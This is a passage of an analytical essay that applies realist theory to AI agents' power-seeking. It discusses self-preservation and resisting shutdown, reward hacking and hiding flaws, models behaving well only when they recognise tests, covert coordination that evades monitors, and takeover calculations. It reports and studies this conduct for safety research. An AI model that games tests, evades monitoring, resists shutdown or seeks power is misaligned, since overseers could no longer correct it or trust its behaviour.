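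The power to do harm is also very unevenly spread. Great powers are dangerous to each other partly because they are comparable in strength, but a cloud provider can switch off an agent that cannot do the same in return. For most agents in late 2026, the people and companies that ran them were therefore a bigger threat than other AIs. An agent acting out of fear might then turn against humans long before it turned against other AIs.

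### Could AIs read each other's intentions?

Rosato was pessimistic about great powers because nobody can inspect the intentions in a leader's mind. AI agents' intentions might be easier to inspect. B could give A its weights, the stored parameters that define the model. A could then run a copy of B through thousands of staged opportunities for betrayal, or examine the copy's internal computations as it decides what to do. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation and transparency among the promising remedies for a lack of trust. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a more limited form of inspection as already typical, in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning.

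How well inspection works depends on features of today's models that may not last. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and found that existing methods largely worked because models reasoned in readable text, had limited ability to game their tests, and had internal representations that people could interpret. AISI identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and one was already visible, with models increasingly recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had tracked such properties across AISI's tests of new models and found that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

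In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put two of Anthropic's models in an environment where they could cheat, and in some runs told them it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Telling them this reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7% for the newer model, Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the older Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that good behaviour in an obvious test is becoming weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

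A could have much less reason to trust B if a hostile B can recognise when it is being tested. As an invented example, suppose a peaceful B would pass A's test 95% of the time and a hostile B only 20% of the time. If A starts with even odds, a pass makes it about 83% sure that B is peaceful. But if a hostile B recognises nine tests in ten and behaves in those just as a peaceful B would, a pass leaves A only about 52% sure. More tests of the same kind would help very little.

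Looking inside a model may still reveal what its behaviour conceals. Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos 5.2 during audits. It found that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% or less for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The figure is still mildly encouraging for mutual inspection, because investigators with the right tools can detect some of the awareness. But Anthropic had full access to its own model, and a rival would rarely get that.

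Asking B about its intentions would be even less useful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident at AISI in simulation and found that the Anthropic model involved, Mythos 5, frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. B's answers about right and wrong could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to what it would do.

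Groups of agents are harder to inspect than single ones. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can hide coordination in ordinary-looking messages, even from an observer who reads every one. If so, A might inspect B and a third agent, C, find no threat in either, and still miss an alliance between them.

Inspection is also risky for B, because anyone who holds a copy of its weights can search them for weaknesses. Sharing the weights would be the most reassuring thing B could do, but also one of the most dangerous, as was true of NATO's proposed "defensive defense". Hammond and colleagues suggest research on privacy-preserving monitoring, which might let B prove a particular fact about itself without revealing everything.

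AIs may have one advantage over states in the longer run. Mearsheimer's last objection to trust was that a friendly state may get hostile leaders. An AI can change too, since its operator can retrain it, perhaps overnight. But its weights change only if somebody changes them, so with suitable safeguards on its hardware, B might be able to prove that it is still running the version A inspected. No government can offer such proof about its successors. However, the proof would cover only B's weights, and B's memory and instructions also affect what it does.

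### Do AI agents plan far enough ahead?

Hendrycks says that developers often give AI agents long-term goals and design them to be rational. His book also gives a counterexample, a household robot that has to fetch a carton of milk quickly. More money or political influence would make the robot more capable, but getting either would take far longer than fetching the milk. An agent with a short task therefore has little use for power, even if power would help with almost any goal.

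A short planning horizon also weakens fear as a motive. In the simple model of a bid for dominance, an agent with a 1% yearly risk of destruction has about a 99.98% chance of surviving a week of restraint, so if it looks only a week ahead, no realistic bid is worth the risk.

The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A project can also outlast any one agent, as the handover on the OpenAI agents' message board shows. In the OpenLife experiment, the agent sami began each waking period with no memory and reconstructed itself from its predecessor's diary. It later rewrote its description of itself around a greeting to the next self who would wake up. The researchers did not take this as proof of a stable identity, but it resembles the awareness of persisting through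 time that Clarkson thinks competition for security requires. However, being able to work for months does not give an agent a goal that lasts for centuries, and in the model, poor bids for dominance looked attractive only over horizons that long.

AI agents' rationality is more doubtful than their foresight. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its human targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for that conclusion. Realists assume that states know their rivals are real. An agent that thinks its opponent is part of a test may ignore both threats of retaliation and reassurance, so the deterrence and spiral models offer little guidance on handling this kind of error.

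### What favours striking first?

Cyber operations are the most likely way for AI agents to attack one another, and they have several features that Jervis associated with danger. Searching software for flaws helps with both repairing it and breaking into it, so A cannot easily tell whether B is preparing to defend itself or to attack. B may also lose its means of attack if it waits, because A may find and patch any secret flaw B could use. Sourbut describes much of cyberdefence as finding flaws at least as soon as attackers do and patching them.

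Speed makes waiting even riskier. Coleman relays a November 2026 report by Google's threat team that attackers had, for the first time, fully automated both finding flaws and exploiting them. The team expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within six months. Deterrence is also weaker if the victim doesn't know whom to punish. When an attacker stole customer data from Bell Canada in November 2026, the company said it did not know who was responsible.

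A rough calculation shows when these features would make a first strike tempting. Suppose A has a 90% chance of surviving if it strikes first, and a 20% chance if B does. If p is the probability that B will attack, A survives by waiting with probability 1 − 0.8p, so striking first gives it a better chance if p is above 12.5%. B can make the same calculation, which would produce the kind of crisis that Jervis thought dangerous even between peaceful agents. But if backups and stronger defences raised A's chance of surviving B's attack to 80%, A would do better to wait unless p was above 50%.

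The higher survival figure may be more accurate for many agents. An agent with copies in several places is hard to destroy in one attack, and the surviving copies can retaliate. Cyberattacks already cost trillions of dollars a year, yet Sourbut considers the damage largely manageable. Attackers also reveal themselves. AISI first noticed the July incident because its agent had used Tor, a network for concealing who is online. If A and B both depend on the same few cloud providers, an attack broad enough to disable B might well disable A.

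The attacks of 2026 hit companies and software projects, not rival AI agents able to strike back. They are good evidence that attacking is becoming faster and needs fewer people, but much weaker evidence that striking first would benefit the attacker, because that depends on what the victim could still do afterwards.

In a 2022 LessWrong post listing possible AI catastrophes, David Dalrymple (davidad) described a scenario in which AI makes attack easier than defence and developers only partly succeed in aligning AI systems with human wishes. Such systems might be unable to make credible commitments to one another, for instance because they are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their operators. Other systems have little reason to trust a system's promise not to attack if its operators can order an attack tomorrow. The best strategy for militaries that rely on AI might then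 include risky pre-emptive strikes, followed by retaliation that escalates until it threatens everyone's existence.

Davidad only sketches this possibility in a sentence, but it exposes a conflict between keeping an AI under human control and letting it make binding promises, since an obedient AI is limited in what it can promise. But the operators' own promises are no more binding under anarchy, so obedient AIs would leave states about as able to commit as they are now. The dangers of a greater power to commit, according to Hammond and colleagues, include threats, extortion and rigid promises that turn out to be mistakes. An AI that could bind itself never to strike first could presumably also bind itself to strike unless its rival gave way.

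## Would goals or competition make AIs seek power even without fear?

Mearsheimer's states seek power because they are afraid. Writers on AI safety usually make a similar prediction for a different reason. They argue that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI might seek it even if nothing threatened it. If they are right, protecting an AI from threats would not stop it from seeking power.

### Power as a means to other goals

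Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and their goals, and to acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a careful designer might be able to remove them.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. He distinguished an agent's final goals, which it values for their own sake, from the means it uses to reach them. According to the thesis, some means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The standard examples are surviving and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns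 the whole planet into computing hardware to do it.

Suppose A and B are now AIs. A wants to cure as many diseases as possible, and B runs half of the region's data centres. B is harmless, but its computers would speed up A's research. Even if the unbreakable wall from the earlier example protected A, it would have a reason to open the gate and get them. In the terms used here for states, A is a greedy agent, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake and isn't hostile toward B.

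### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the thesis for a simple kind of world called a Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states, and the agent's moves take it from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent plans perfectly, always making the moves that earn it the most reward over time.

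Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and gets an average of 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there averages 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random draws. The second agent has more power in this sense, even though it doesn't control anyone else.

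Their main result compares two moves. Suppose one move opens up all the options that the other does, perhaps under different labels, plus some more, and the agent can reach each set of options only through the corresponding move. Then the move with more options is best for at least as many reward functions as the other. They count reward functions by taking any one and shuffling its numbers among the states in every possible way. For example, suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it settle in either of two other states. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three end states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and one of the other states gets it in four, so staying on is best in two-thirds of cases. If staying on led to 99 possible end states, it would be best in 99% of cases.

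Gaining power can take an agent out of its way, so the result is not true by definition. A railway station gives access to more places than a side street, but going there doesn't help someone on the side street who wants the shop next door. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one move leads to a state with more power than another move does (3/4 against 2/3), but is the best move for only a third of randomly chosen goals.

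The theorem supports the claim that agents tend to keep their options open, above all by staying switched on. This claim is much weaker than offensive realism, since A can often keep its options open by leaving B alone. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An attack can also close off options. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has pointed out that an AI that disempowered humanity might have fewer agents to interact with.

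The assumption of perfect planning matters less than it seems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) considered a range of decision-makers, including ones that learn from experience and ones far from optimal, and found similar tendencies in many that are "retargetable", meaning roughly that one can point the same procedure at different outcomes. But in May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the original result, calling the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

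### Predicting an agent whose goals are unknown

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards over time. His agents move through a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. At each position in the tree, an agent can choose from a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the outcomes. The wider the range of lotteries, the more power the agent has.

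Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by giving it a random utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The method of drawing these numbers must favour no outcome over another, rule out no set of preferences, and have no chance of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes. This "random agent" maximises its expected utility. A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the one with less, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with more, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses that position with probability 1.

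The strength of the result depends on what "a wider range" means, and he tests four definitions.

| The more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence that Tarsney proves |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to go further in every direction | Absolute |
| The same as in the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
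| The same as in the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

The second row describes resources such as extra money or computing power, if these raise an agent's chances of success whatever its goal. An agent will accept at least a small risk to gain this kind of power. Survival usually fits the first two rows, because a surviving agent could always do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died. The last two rows allow for power over different things, such as a port and a mine.

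But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what a random agent will choose. In his counterexample, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the others equally likely, while another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. With ten outcomes, an agent that dislikes only one of them is certain to avoid it in the first position and has a 92% chance of avoiding it in the second. An agent that likes only one of them has an 11% chance of getting it in the first position and a 25% chance in the second. The two agents would choose different positions, so an observer who knows nothing about their goals can't say which position gives more useful power.

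This disagreement resembles the one between defensive and offensive realists. Like a strong wall, a veto prevents the worst without giving its owner control over anyone else. So the fact that power is useful for most goals doesn't settle which theory an AI would fit.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility would never prefer another position to absolute power, and would find near-absolute power almost as attractive. His thesis is therefore more informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may reveal little about AIs in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for such power and seeking power is risky.

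Mearsheimer makes a similar exception for a potential hegemon, a state with a realistic chance of dominating its region, which he expects to try. But regional hegemony is far from absolute power. Strong rivals also strengthen the argument from fear and weaken the argument from goals, because they give an agent more to fear but make near-absolute power harder to reach. Fear would therefore be the better reason to expect a struggle for dominance among several AIs of similar strength, and goals would be the better reason if one AI were far ahead.

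Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. They all have absolute power over the order at once. Realists care about relative power, where one agent's share grows only if another's shrinks. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the formal analysis to others.

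### From usefulness to pursuit

Bostrom argued that because power would be useful to agents, they will probably pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no one has adequately supported this inference. For example, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe must also show that AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

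In a struggle for dominance among AIs, one AI could subdue another and leave humans in charge. But Thorstad's objection still applies, because the first AI might have scruples about how it treats the second.

He also objects to the counting in Turner and colleagues' theorem. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland could offer more options than the rest of the world, so by the same counting most reward functions would favour going there. Developers could then make AIs safe just by telling them about it. This seems absurd, presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. If so, the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do, and the theorem gives little reason to expect it to resist shutdown.

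This is a good objection to the counting, but the informal argument still holds. If A wants to cure diseases, it has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, because it would cure nobody in either. That reason comes from having a goal in the outside world, not from the number of options.

Thorstad argues more fundamentally that training does not pick an AI's values at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and being able to blackmail or murder her as well doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal. A capable AI with reasonably good training could likewise learn that some ways of getting power are wrong. As evidence, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave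 sensible moral reasons.

That evidence is weak, because a model can give the right answer and still act badly, as Mythos 5 often did in the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues.

The best reply to Thorstad is that, although an agent won't necessarily pursue what would be useful to it, something has to stop it from doing so. Thorstad's scruples stop him, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will share them. Tarsney adds that if we know nothing about an agent's attitude to power, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it, so the usefulness of power could still make the agent more likely to seek it than not. He also notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be enough to worry about. But developers know something about what they train, and Tarsney gives no argument that the goals of real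 AIs will be anything like random. Judging how far the thesis applies to real AIs therefore requires evidence about training, which none of the theorems contains.

Scruples could also be common without being universal. If each of 100 independently trained agents had a 1% chance of lacking them, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would lack them. How much harm that agent could do would depend partly on the other 99.

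### The chance and cost of failure

An agent without scruples may still decide that a bid for power is not worth it. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, compares an AI's best option for seizing power with its best option for behaving. The choice depends on how likely the bid is to succeed, how much the AI would gain from success, how bad failure would be, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to seize power, and how satisfied it would be if it behaved.

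We can combine these in a simple calculation with invented numbers. Suppose A values success at 100, failure at −100 and behaving well at 60, and subtracts 15 for the lying and hacking a bid for power requires, whether or not it succeeds. If p is its chance of success, a bid is worth 100p − 100(1 − p) − 15, which is more than 60 only if p is above 87.5%. If failure were worth 0 instead of −100, p would have to be above 75%.

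The same calculation can include fear. If A thinks B may destroy it, behaving is worth less, perhaps 30, and with failure still at −100, the chance of success A needs falls from 87.5% to 72.5%. An AI could therefore be both ambitious and afraid, and perhaps neither motive would be enough on its own to make it seek power.

A concession can make behaving more valuable to an AI, but it can also make a bid for power more likely to succeed. Suppose A's chance of success is 85%, which is low enough that it behaves, and its owners then give it more data centres to keep it content. This raises the value of behaving from 60 to 65 and the chance A needs to 90%. But if the data centres also raise its actual chance to 92%, A will make the bid they were meant to prevent. This is the danger described in the deterrence model, and it would not arise if the concession made A happier without making it stronger.

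Carlsmith thinks that the usual argument for AI takeover skips such calculations because it assumes an AI so far ahead that it could easily take over in many different ways. Such an AI could ignore the consequences of failure, and it could probably find a way to take over that didn't violate any of its scruples. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough to motivate it. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI will be in this position, especially if progress is very fast. But he thinks this is far from certain, since many slightly weaker AIs would already exist and could help to restrain it. He adds that relying on them is dangerous, because they might join the takeover attempt or turn against humans separately.

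In less extreme cases, Carlsmith recommends working on both an AI's motives and its options. Societies prevent crime in the same way, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult.

### Selection for power-seekers

Competition might fill the world with power-seeking agents even if seeking power were rarely rational. Waltz borrowed this kind of reasoning from economists who argued in the 1950s that markets reward successful firms whether or not anyone planned their success. One of them, Stephen Enke, compared such firms to houseflies that are inside a warm house on a cold night but are no cleverer than the flies dying outside.

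Rendall thinks Waltz was wrong about what competition between states rewards. Survival is easy enough that countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage it, but becoming and remaining a great power is hard. The states that do so tend to behave as if they were maximising their influence rather than their security. Sweden dropped out of the competition after the seventeenth century and had three fairly tranquil centuries. Prussia kept competing and became the core of a very powerful Germany, which twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up divided. Rendall compares great powers to the people at a casino's top tables, who face bad odds but can't play there without staking a lot.

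If he is right, the most influential agents could be reckless even though recklessness is usually a mistake. Similarly, most AIs might be content with modest resources, while the few that shaped events might be those that had taken big risks and succeeded. Such agents might not respond to reassurance, because they would have the same habits whether or not they were in danger.

In *The evolution of offensive realism*, Johnson and Thayer (2016) apply natural selection to people instead of states. They find that self-help, the pursuit of power and fear of outsiders were useful to our ancestors and are common among primates. They suggest that offensive realism may describe human nature more than the international system. If so, the record of human states is a poorer guide to AIs, which have no such ancestry, though they might pick up some of these traits from human writing. Johnson and Thayer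 also point out that the same traits can lead to cooperation and alliances.

Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs will undergo natural selection. Selection requires variation between agents, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast agents spread. AIs meet all three conditions, since developers build many different models, reuse successful designs and drop unpopular ones. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish AIs, by which he means AIs that spread at the expense of others, whatever their intentions. He is predicting which agents will become common and influential, and he adds that an individual agent "will not necessarily shore up power".

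How quickly that would happen depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose power-seekers begin as 1% of all agents and multiply 20% faster than the rest in each generation. They would be half the population after about 25 generations and 99% after about 50. With only a 2% advantage, they would need more than 230 generations to reach half. If humans found and deleted a fifth of them in each generation, the 20% advantage would become a 4% disadvantage, and they would slowly die out. Selection can therefore work for or against power-seeking, depending on what helps an agent spread.

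### What do AI developers select for?

AIs spread mainly because people find them useful, as wheat did across much of the world. Spreading this way doesn't require seeking power. Developers have strong reasons to reject a model that disobeys them, and customers have reasons not to buy it.

But developers also favour some of the traits that make power-seeking possible. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists reasons to expect AIs that pursue goals: such behaviour is economically valuable, and training may produce it unintentionally. Some tasks also require long-term planning. Carlsmith gives the example of helping a company grow over five years, although he sees no strong commercial case for AIs that plan without any time limit. Hendrycks argues that competition rewards firms for handing over control to AIs, because human supervision is slow and expensive. In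 *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner also worries about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, but he finds no good evidence that language models will become an existential threat without anyone prompting them toward a large-scale task.

Developers can also only select against the power-seeking they notice. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass and still misbehave elsewhere. AISI found that models are getting better at recognising tests, so selection for obedience may become less reliable as it becomes more important.

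Rendall's account of states suggests that selection can work in opposite directions at different levels. Competition between great powers rewards the pursuit of influence, but voters in a democracy tend to reward politicians who keep them safe. He thinks this is why much of Europe now behaves as defensive realists expect. For AIs, the two levels might be competition between companies or states, which rewards whatever wins, and each company's or state's choice of models, which rewards obedience.

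Rendall uses an example from business to show that the most ruthless competitors don't always win. Worker-run firms seem to care more about preserving jobs than about maximising profit, yet many survive for decades against conventional rivals. They appear to be more productive, partly because their workers are better motivated and need less supervision. A trustworthy AI might have a similar advantage, since its owners could give it more work and spend less on monitoring it.

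That advantage would mean little to agents outside anyone's control, because they have no owners to please. Those that were good at obtaining computing power and copying themselves would become more common, unless doing so got them caught. Hendrycks's remedy is a "Leviathan", a collective that stops its members from gaining at one another's expense. If it could also protect them, it would end the anarchy that both kinds of realism assume.

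## Does it matter whether an AI's goals can be satisfied?

On Carlsmith's account, the better off an AI would be if it behaved, the less reason it has to try to take power. How well off it would be depends partly on how much it wants. A satiable goal, such as keeping one car painted red, can be completely or almost completely fulfilled with limited resources. An AI with an insatiable goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, always has far more to gain. If AIs turned out to have satiable goals, humans or other AIs might be able to keep the peace by giving them a small amount of resources.

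### Satiable goals and contented states

An agent can be greedy and satiable, or want only safety and never have enough of it, because greed depends on what the agent wants and satiability depends on how much of it would be enough. Satiable AIs resemble states that want only security and stop when they have enough, and insatiable AIs resemble greedy states, but neither comparison always holds.

| | A limited amount is enough | Nothing short of dominance is enough |
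|---|---|---|
| Wants only safety | One of Waltz's sensible states | One of Mearsheimer's great powers |
| Wants something else | France after 1871; an AI that wants one red car | An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible |

France wanted Alsace-Lorraine back largely for reasons other than security, so it counts as greedy here, but regaining the province would have satisfied that particular want.

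A satiable goal can also take vast resources to satisfy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. In an online supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they point out that an AI might be content with a single galaxy and still compete with humans for it.

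An agent whose goal can be satisfied may still be aggressive. A hungry person may steal food even though one meal would be enough. An AI that already has everything it wants may still attack anyone who could take it away. Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans could threaten a satisfied AI by building a rival to it. Giving the AI more of what it wants would not remove that threat.

### How $394 could prevent a rebellion

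The most detailed proposal for making AIs easy to satisfy comes from the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they recommend training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra dollar is worth less to an AI than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its other goals might still be wrong, but people could pay it not to rebel.

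Their main example uses the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. Utility is 0 at $0, about 0.63 at $100 and about 0.99 at $500. It keeps rising after that but never reaches 1, even if the AI gets the whole universe.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it vast wealth, worth practically 1, and failure would leave it with $0, worth 0, so rebelling is worth 0.5. Humans have promised it x dollars if it cooperates, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance they will pay, so cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).

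The AI prefers to cooperate if that is more than 0.5. This requires e^(−0.01x) to be less than 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. An offer of $394 is enough, which is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if future payments are discounted at 10% a year.

An AI with linear utility, which values every dollar equally, would demand far more. Even if it were certain to be paid, it would want more than half of everything to give up an even chance of getting it all. If it thought payment only 51% likely, it would want more than 98%. An AI with that much could probably take the rest, and it would have good reason to doubt that anyone would honour such an offer.

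More generally, the payment must exceed 100 × ln(q/(q − p)) dollars, where q is the AI's estimate of the chance of being paid and p is its estimate of the chance of a successful rebellion. The first row below is Thornley and MacAskill's example, and the other rows are calculated with the same formula.

| Chance of being paid (q) | Chance of successful rebellion (p) | Payment to the risk-averse AI | Share of everything for an AI with linear utility |
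|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $394 | 98% |
| 90% | 50% | $82 | 56% |
| 99% | 90% | $240 | 91% |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | 99% |
| 99% | 99% or more | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The last row shows that the method fails if the AI thinks being paid is no more likely than a successful rebellion. In that case, no amount of pay will persuade it, because pay can never be worth more than 1 and success is already worth almost that. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method may fail for extremely powerful AIs, which could be almost certain of winning. They hope to make deals with earlier, less confident AIs, paying them to reveal any hidden goals and help with research on making later AIs safe.

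The example also depends on a failed rebellion leaving the AI with nothing. If the AI could keep $100 after a failed rebellion, rebelling would be worth about 0.82, which is more than a 51% chance of any payment would be worth. Taking away what an AI gains by rebelling therefore matters as much as paying it to behave.

The price depends on how quickly the AI's utility levels off. If the 0.01 in the function were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think a highly capable AI's work could easily be worth. If it were a trillion times smaller, the AI would still be satiable in the sense used here, but the price would be about $394 trillion, or several years of the world's economic output, which nobody could afford.

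An AI that is too risk-averse, and so very easily satisfied, might never try to conquer anyone but still constantly steal small amounts. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. The AI in the main example would cooperate. If its risk-aversion coefficient were 0.1 instead of 0.01, it would steal, because $10 would already take it most of the way to full satisfaction.

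Payments this small also don't risk strengthening the AI they are meant to keep content. Thornley and MacAskill compare paying AIs to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine barely improves their chances in a coup, but it may make them less inclined to attempt one. Thornley and MacAskill also recommend paying each running copy of a model separately, in case copies don't care about one another's pay.

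### Satisfying the cheap preferences

Thornley and MacAskill want developers to train AIs to be easily satisfied. Others think today's training may already produce some preferences that take very little to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give its work a high score. Developers would need almost no resources to supply the score. If they refuse, the AI may cheat to get it, turning a potentially cooperative relationship into an adversarial one.

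Mallen compares such preferences to hunger. Good people feel hunger even though it isn't a moral motive, and most people would lie or steal only if they had no other way to eat. He applies the idea to a scenario by Ajeya Cotra in which an AI called Alex hides flaws in its work to earn more reward. The developers punish the cheating they catch, which teaches Alex to cheat in ways they can't catch. Eventually it is confident enough to take over. In Mallen's alternative, the developers give Alex full reward for every task unless they catch it undermining their control, so it has much less to gain from a takeover.

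Developers would look for a payment that the AI likes about as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would pay this whenever the AI seemed to be cooperating, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. An AI whose unintended preferences were all cheap would then rebel only if its chance of success were above 99% of its confidence in being paid. Similarly, in Thornley and MacAskill's example, $394 leaves the AI about 98% satisfied, so a 51% chance of payment is worth as much to it as a 50% chance of successful rebellion.

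It may be hard to find out what an AI wants. When Mallen tried part of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, offering money for charity, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. It chose a donation in one of two attempts and rejected both options in the other. Mallen is unsure whether to believe the denials, because a summary of the model's reasoning suggested it might have thought such preferences were unwelcome.

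The proposal may also let an AI's worse motives determine what it does. If 90% of an AI's motivation could be satisfied with few resources and the other 10% were ambitious, Mallen says, satisfying the first part would make the AI in effect wholly ambitious. A government can have a similar problem, because people who oppose the regime have more time to organise a rebellion when they no longer struggle to find food.

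He qualifies this by adding that the easily satisfied preferences still make the AI care about getting caught. Suppose high scores are worth 90 to the AI and power is worth 10, and it loses everything if caught. If it already gets the scores, it will risk them for power only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it gets neither, it has nothing to lose and may try at almost any odds. Satisfying these preferences therefore makes an open bid for power much less attractive, but it doesn't discourage sabotage that the AI thinks nobody could detect. It might even encourage it, because the AI would no longer be busy chasing scores.

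For this reason Mallen thinks developers should be fairly confident that worse preferences won't replace the ones they satisfy. He thinks the case for his proposal is strongest for an AI that mostly wants to help, can't yet plausibly take over, and does sloppy safety research because it is preoccupied with its scores. He doesn't expect the method to keep working on AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

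### Does one insatiable goal make the whole AI insatiable?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could satisfy a superintelligence. They expect an AI to have many complicated goals, and if even one of them is insatiable, the AI will want all the resources it can get. A person can also have both satiable and insatiable goals. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface but stops worrying about oxygen once there is enough. The same person might keep improving the world for as long as that was easy, and this second goal makes them insatiable overall because there is always more to do.

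Whether this undermines deals with AIs depends on whether the AI's utility is bounded, meaning that it has a ceiling however much the AI gets. Suppose the AI that $394 would satisfy also had a goal for which every dollar added a trillionth of a point, without limit. Resources worth 10^30 dollars would then add a million trillion points. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this AI, which would give up any affordable salary for a one-in-a-million chance at those resources.

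But suppose the additional goal is bounded too, and contributes at most 5% of the AI's total utility even if the AI gets the whole universe. The AI will always want more, so it is still insatiable in their sense. Yet if it is sure of its pay, it will risk that pay only if its chance of success is at least about 95%. An AI can therefore always want more without being willing to risk much for it, as with Thornley and MacAskill's original AI, which also always prefers more wealth to less.

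The two versions would be very hard to tell apart. In a choice between prizes of up to $1,000, the unbounded goal would add at most a billionth of a point, so both AIs would choose alike in almost every test. Thornley and MacAskill propose training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but even at $100,000 the unbounded goal would add only a ten-millionth of a point. Good results would show that the AI is cautious with sums of that size but could not rule out a small unbounded goal that matters only when the AI has a chance at everything.

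Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with a single modest goal might never be certain of having achieved it. An AI that wanted a car to be red could spend more and more resources on checking the colour. This objection applies even if utility is bounded. But because a probability cannot exceed 100%, the AI has less to gain from further checks as it becomes more certain. If it is 99.9% sure that the car is red, taking over the world could raise that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. If a failed takeover would mean losing the car, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. Wanting certainty therefore gives the AI a reason to collect resources when it can do so safely, but also a reason to avoid dangerous gambles.

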